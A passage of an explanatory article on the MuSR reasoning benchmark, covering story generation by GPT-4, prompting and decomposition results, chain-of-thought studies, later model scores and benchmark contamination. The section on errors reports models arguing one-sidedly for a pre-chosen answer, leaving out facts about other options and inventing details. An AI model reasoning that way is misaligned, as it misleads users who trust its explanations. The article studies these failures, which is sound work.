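| With chapters | 93% | 60% | 82% | 65% |
| With chapters and validators | 95% | 84% | 87% | 58% |

Generating a whole mystery from a single prompt lost about a third of the clues (62% were kept according to the paper's text, 67% according to its table). Writing the mystery in chapters kept nearly all of them and more than doubled the length. For object placements, chapters also doubled the length but made almost no difference to the share of facts kept.

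The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Sprague and colleagues want MuSR to be difficult, but in this experiment they take low accuracy as a sign that the stories are ambiguous or unsolvable. On that reading, validators made the mysteries more coherent, since accuracy rose from 60% to 84%. But accuracy on object placements fell with each addition, which would mean the full procedure made those stories worse. The additions may instead have removed shortcuts and left harder but fair problems. The human score of 95.0% favours this explanation, although no one tested people on the earlier versions. Each version also had only 25 stories, so a single story changes accuracy by four percentage points.

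### GPT-4 as the author

A test written by GPT-4 might be unusually easy for GPT-4, or might contain its mistakes. The MuSR paper argues that GPT-4 writes each story from facts it isn't given when it later tries to solve it, so having written the text gives it no simple route to the answer. The paper also argues that a story is a fair test for any solver as long as it preserves those facts, and cites the human results as evidence that the stories usually do.

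This is a good answer to the first worry, and GPT-4 scored below people in all three domains. The second worry is only partly resolved. The paper does not evaluate the commonsense facts separately, because its authors found them very sensible on inspection, and GPT-4 itself judged whether the stories had kept their clues. The only independent check is the human one, which covers about one problem in seven.

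Weaker models were much worse at generating the mysteries. GPT-3.5 produced 50 after the group had edited the prompts and allowed more retries, but many of the reasoning trees had serious flaws. In one, GPT-3.5 inferred that Tessa and Melody were alone in the kitchen because Tessa had life insurance and Melody was a police officer. Llama 2 and Mixtral, two models with downloadable weights, could not complete the deductions at all.

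### A benchmark that can be replaced

Del and Fishel collected mysteries written by people, but Sprague and colleagues preferred a synthetic benchmark because it is easier to replace. Once models can solve a fixed set of human-written puzzles, someone has to find or commission harder ones. With MuSR, researchers can run the program again and ask for longer stories or deeper trees. Sprague and colleagues released the code but warned that quality may drop with models other than GPT-4.

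New stories also help if the old ones end up in training data. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), a survey, explains that researchers publish benchmarks online so that others can check their results, while developers collect as much training text as they can from the internet. A model may therefore be trained on the test questions, and its score will then overstate its ability. New stories at least cannot have appeared word for word in earlier training data.

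In 2023, MuSR's ability to generate harder problems was still partly untested. GPT-4 often failed to produce facts complex enough to break down further, and Durrett and his coauthors found that trees with only one or two levels gave the best level of detail for a story. They expected better models to allow deeper trees. People would also need to check each new edition, the step that a program cannot repeat.

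Replacing MuSR's stories with new ones may not be enough to deal with leaks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) recommend continually refreshing benchmarks, but they found that training on regenerated MuSR problems raises scores on other MuSR problems too. A model trained on old stories could therefore have an advantage on new ones built to the same plan.

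## What did MuSR show about language models, and what does a score mean now?

In 2023, GPT-4 solved most MuSR stories when its prompt explained the method, but only asking it to reason made almost no difference. Sprague and colleagues compared five prompts. The first contained only the story and the question, and the second also asked for chain-of-thought. The third, CoT+, added a description of how to solve that type of problem, such as checking each suspect for means, motive and opportunity. The fourth added one solved example, and the fifth added three.

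| GPT-4's prompt | Murder mysteries | Object placements | Team allocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and question only | 64.8% | 43.0% | 64.0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 65.6% | 41.8% | 64.4% |
| CoT+ | 80.4% | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| CoT+ and one solved example | 86.0% | 72.3% | 88.4% |
| CoT+ and three solved examples | 84.8% | 71.5% | 89.6% |
| *Random guessing* | 50.0% | 24.6% | 33.3% |
| *People (majority of three)* | 94.1% | 95.0% | 100% |

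On team allocations, the description added only four points, but a single solved example added another 20. GPT-3.5 needed more examples, scoring 40.4% on the same task with CoT+, 50.4% with one example and 78.8% with three. Part of the difficulty was evidently working out how to use the clues, as well as finding them.

The human annotators also had the CoT+ instructions, so the CoT+ row is the fairest comparison. Even with its best prompt, GPT-4 scored below the weakest annotator in every domain. The gap was almost 13 points for object placements. For mysteries and team allocations it was about two points, which could easily be chance.

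Smaller models did much worse. With CoT+, three sizes of Vicuna and two of Llama 2 scored between 48.4% and 50.8% on the mysteries, no better than guessing. The MuSR paper describes these models as slightly above chance in every domain, but its own table shows all three Vicuna models below chance on team allocations. On object placements, only the largest Llama 2 model (42.2%) beat the rule of choosing the most frequently mentioned location.

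### Giving part of the work to a program

Sprague and colleagues also tested three methods that impose a structure on the reasoning, one in each domain.

For the mysteries, decomposed prompting had GPT-4 judge means, motive and opportunity in separate prompts, then chose the suspect with the most of the three, breaking ties at random. This method scored 77.6%, slightly below GPT-4 with CoT+. With a solved example it scored 86.0%, the same as GPT-4 with an example but without decomposition.

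SymbolicToM, the method for object placements, builds a graph of who believes what as it goes through a story. It scored 23.8%, about the same as guessing. Its designers developed it for template-based stories where one sentence contains a whole event, unlike in MuSR.

Program-aided language models (PAL), the method used for team allocations, worked best. The language model reads the anecdotes, assigns a number to each skill and relationship, and writes a short program to add up the scores. Without a solved example, PAL scored 77.2%, against 68.4% for GPT-4 with CoT+. According to the paper's text, PAL also won with one solved example, but in the revised tables PAL scored 87.2% and GPT-4 88.4%, a difference of three stories out of 250. So the program helped when GPT-4 had only a description of the method, but not once it had seen a solved example.

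### Errors in the written reasoning

Sprague and colleagues read the reasoning that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote for five problems in each domain. They describe the kinds of error without counting them, so their analysis shows which errors can occur but not how often.

Many responses gave an answer first and then argued for it. Other responses were subtler, giving the answer later but presenting evidence for only one option and leaving out relevant facts about the other. Every sentence in such an argument can be true, so a reader would have to go back to the story to notice what was left out.

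In other responses, the models ignored the instructions. They chose a murderer based only on a strong motive, or counted how well two people worked together after assigning them to different tasks. They also invented characters' actions and whereabouts, confused one person with another, and occasionally gave an answer that contradicted their own reasoning.

Language models still make one-sided arguments. *Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search* (2026) describes a MuSR mystery in which someone kills Wilhelmina with a crossbow. Isabelle belongs to an archery club and was in the kitchen at the time. Nicole, the murderer, owns a medieval crossbow, was at the scene all day and has a history of acquaintances dying suspiciously. The researchers used Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several lines of reasoning before choosing an answer. Most of the lines concluded that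 Isabelle was the murderer, giving the same two reasons, her skill and her presence, in different words. Because these lines repeated one argument, a user who took their agreement as confirmation would have been misled.

MuSR's published scores count only final answers, so they do not penalise any of this unless the answer is wrong. On a two-suspect mystery, a model with worthless reasoning will still be right half the time. A grader could in principle use the reasoning trees to check which clues a model found and what it concluded from them.

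### Where chain-of-thought helps

The weak effect of plain chain-of-thought on MuSR raised the question of how much it helps in general. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a study from Durrett's group, collected 1,218 published comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers, from 110 papers at three 2024 conferences. The study also tested 14 models on 20 datasets with and without chain-of-thought.

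In the published results, chain-of-thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. For everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with it and 56.1% without. The group's own experiments gave a similar picture:

| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% |
| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2% | 56.1% |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% |
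| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% |

Even the gain on knowledge questions came partly from math. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

To find out why, the researchers separated planning from execution on mathematics and logic problems. A model first translated the problem into a formal plan, such as a Python program. It then answered directly from the plan, worked through the plan in words, or passed it to another program to run. Working through the plan in words usually beat answering directly, but having a program run it usually beat both. They concluded that chain-of-thought mainly helps a model carry out steps and track the results, and that a conventional program does this better when one is available.

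MuSR falls between the two kinds of task. The authors call a problem symbolic if it has a natural and widely accepted formal version, as "12 × 4" does. They class MuSR as semi-symbolic because a formal rule identifies the murderer, but no formal system can decide whether an anecdote amounts to a motive. The effect of chain-of-thought varied greatly between its three domains:

| Model (direct answer → chain-of-thought) | Murder mysteries | Object placements | Team allocations |
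|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% → 87.6% | 45.3% → 67.6% | 63.6% → 64.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.4% → 85.2% | 51.2% → 69.5% | 63.2% → 80.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6% → 73.6% | 43.8% → 65.6% | 66.8% → 65.2% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 64.4% → 80.8% | 45.7% → 61.7% | 66.8% → 58.0% |

On team allocations, chain-of-thought lowered the accuracy of 10 of the 14 models. It began to help only when the prompt included a solved example. The researchers think this is because the prompt's description of the final step is complicated and an example makes it clearer.

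That remark suggests the 2024 prompts described the solution method, as CoT+ had. If so, GPT-4o's 17-point gain on the mysteries is consistent with GPT-4's gain of less than one point from plain chain-of-thought in 2023. Written reasoning may help with these stories mainly when the prompt describes the procedure to follow.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, added MuSR to its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. This gave developers a reason to want a good score. Most later results come from papers that use MuSR to compare a new method with ordinary prompting.

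Two of these papers cover all three domains. In *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 with chain-of-thought and no solved examples. In *ABACUS*, Wang and Zang (2026) tested Kimi K3 at its maximum reasoning setting and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, giving each model four solved examples. Spiesberger and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the mysteries only, before using it to train another model.

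| Model | Murder mysteries | Object placements | Team allocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.0% | 39.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 57.5% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 67.5% | 53.7% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.5% | 82.7% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.6% | – | – |

Prompts and story selection differ between rows, so small gaps in scores mean little. Opus 4.5 did about as well on the mysteries as the average human annotator (92.1%). The strongest models of late 2026 may score higher.

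Kimi K3's results are more surprising. It clearly beat the 2023 version of GPT-4 on object placements, by 10 points, but on mysteries and team allocations it did no better than GPT-4 did when given solved examples. Some of its errors may come from flawed stories, since people checked only a small sample of them. Someone would have to read the stories that strong models get wrong to find out whether the models' answers or the answer key is wrong.

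The methods in both papers raised scores considerably without retraining the model that answers the questions. Lei and colleagues had a model extract recurring procedures, such as checking an alibi, from its own successful attempts. On a new story, the model could call one of these procedures, which ran separately without access to its earlier reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to 86.0% on mysteries and 75.5% on object placements. When it read the same instructions alongside the rest of its work, it scored 78.0% and 50.9%. Running the procedures separately therefore improved accuracy here, but the experiment did not measure whether the model's explanations were faithful.

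Wang and Zang had Kimi K3 write a reusable program for solving one type of problem, given 20 solved examples. For a mystery, the program prompts a small model, Kev-4B, with six questions covering each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, then combines the model's judgements into an answer. This is similar to the decomposed prompting of 2023.

Kev-4B improved from 54.0% to 86.7% on mysteries and from 59.0% to 94.7% on team allocations, beating Kimi K3 in both domains, but it reached only 70.4% on object placements. On mysteries and team allocations, a small model that could judge individual clues needed little more than a fixed procedure to score well, so a high score there doesn't necessarily mean that a model worked out the procedure for itself.

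### Training on the same kind of story

A model can also learn the recipe in training. Spiesberger and colleagues studied semantic duplicates, training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. Their main experiment used Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. From MuSR, it used only the 250 murder mysteries. They could not make good duplicates of the object placement problems because MuSR's published data omits too much of what the generator needs.

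The researchers split the mysteries at random into two halves of 125 and made three kinds of duplicate. For the first, they kept each reasoning tree and had GPT-4 write a new story from it. For the second, they also changed a suspicious fact, and for the third, they changed everything about the innocent suspect. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote a worked solution for each training story. The researchers trained Olmo 3 on one half and tested it on the original stories from both halves.

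| Training stories | Accuracy on the half used in training | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| New stories from the same trees | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| Suspicious fact also changed | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| Innocent suspect's facts all changed | 87.5% | 87.9% |

Training on inexact duplicates raised Olmo 3's accuracy as much as training on exact copies, and its accuracy rose as much on unseen stories as on seen ones, so it had not simply memorised 125 answers. Training on ordinary texts that resembled MuSR stories but were not duplicates barely changed its accuracy.

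The researchers call this shallow generalization, meaning a gain that extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that the gain doesn't extend to related benchmarks is weak. They tested this on True Detective, the collection of human-written mysteries, where random guessing gets about 24%. Olmo 3 scored 28.3% before training and between 27.7% and 29.8% after training on the copies and duplicates. The researchers acknowledge that a model could become noticeably better at detective reasoning and still fail puzzles this hard.

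The two halves may also not have been fully separate, because a random split can put a mystery in one half and its alternative version, in which a different suspect is guilty, in the other. Some "unseen" stories would then have had familiar plots, but remembering the culprit would have given the wrong answer, so simple recall cannot explain the gain.

A second experiment used a smaller dose. The researchers took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 with duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models beat models trained on the clean data by 10 to 11 points on unseen stories:

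| Model | Clean training | Training with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% |

The Olmo 3 result is the least secure. The two versions were level after five passes, and part of the later gap came from the clean model getting worse.

The researchers call this dose realistic, but they estimated it from a set of Python exercises that have many duplicates online. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's later-stage training data or in the 1% sample of its earlier data that they searched. Their experiments show how much contamination could raise a MuSR score but provide no evidence that it has raised Olmo 3's. Companies that keep their training data private may have more duplicates in it or none.

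### Can new stories still protect the test?

Spiesberger and colleagues regard the gains as a distortion of the score, but another explanation is that the models learned how to solve murder mysteries of this kind. Results in their appendix support this explanation. Olmo 3 reached only 81–83% when it trained on worked solutions written by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0% on the mysteries. It reached 86–87% after the same amount of training on solutions written by Opus 4.5. The quality of the explanations affected the score, as it would if Olmo 3 were learning a method from them.

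The 2023 results support the same conclusion. GPT-4 scored 65.6% with plain chain-of-thought and 86.0% when given a description and one solved example, almost exactly the rise that training produced in Olmo 3. GPT-4's improvement wasn't contamination, because the prompt openly supplied the method. But a reader can't tell from a score whether training has already given a model the same help.

Regeneration guards against memorisation, which was clear in the second experiment. After training on exact copies of some stories, Qwen3.5 9B scored 100% on those stories and 75.0% on unseen ones. But regeneration does not remove the advantage of having practised the plan, so a high score is good evidence that a model can apply a known procedure to a long text, and weaker evidence that it could work out how to approach an unfamiliar problem.

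To test the second ability, researchers would have to change the problem as well as the plot. A new edition of MuSR could, for example, involve two accomplices who have the means and the motive between them. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting the main score alongside the score on a related benchmark on which the model already performs well above chance. If only the main score rises, the gain is probably narrow.

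They add that narrow learning may matter less if developers train models on every common task, since most user requests would then be familiar. This is a reasonable defence of the models' usefulness, but a benchmark score would still not measure general reasoning.

Durrett now puts less emphasis on stories like these. In the abstract for an April 2026 talk at Columbia University, *LLM Reasoning Beyond Scaling*, he credits larger amounts of data with enabling models to debug complex code, solve competition mathematics and review literature in depth. Pre-training supplies knowledge, fine-tuning examples teach reasoning in natural language, and reinforcement learning refines that reasoning by having a model practise tasks and receive rewards. Durrett expects scaling to bring further successes, but he names two problems that scaling alone does not solve.

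The first is calibration, or how accurately a model estimates its chance of success. Durrett's group found that telling a model how likely it is to succeed at a task lets it compare the benefits and drawbacks of its options. The second is creativity in connecting ideas, which the group tests with a new benchmark called CREATE. Durrett considers models' weakness in this area a limitation in tasks such as proposing scientific ideas.
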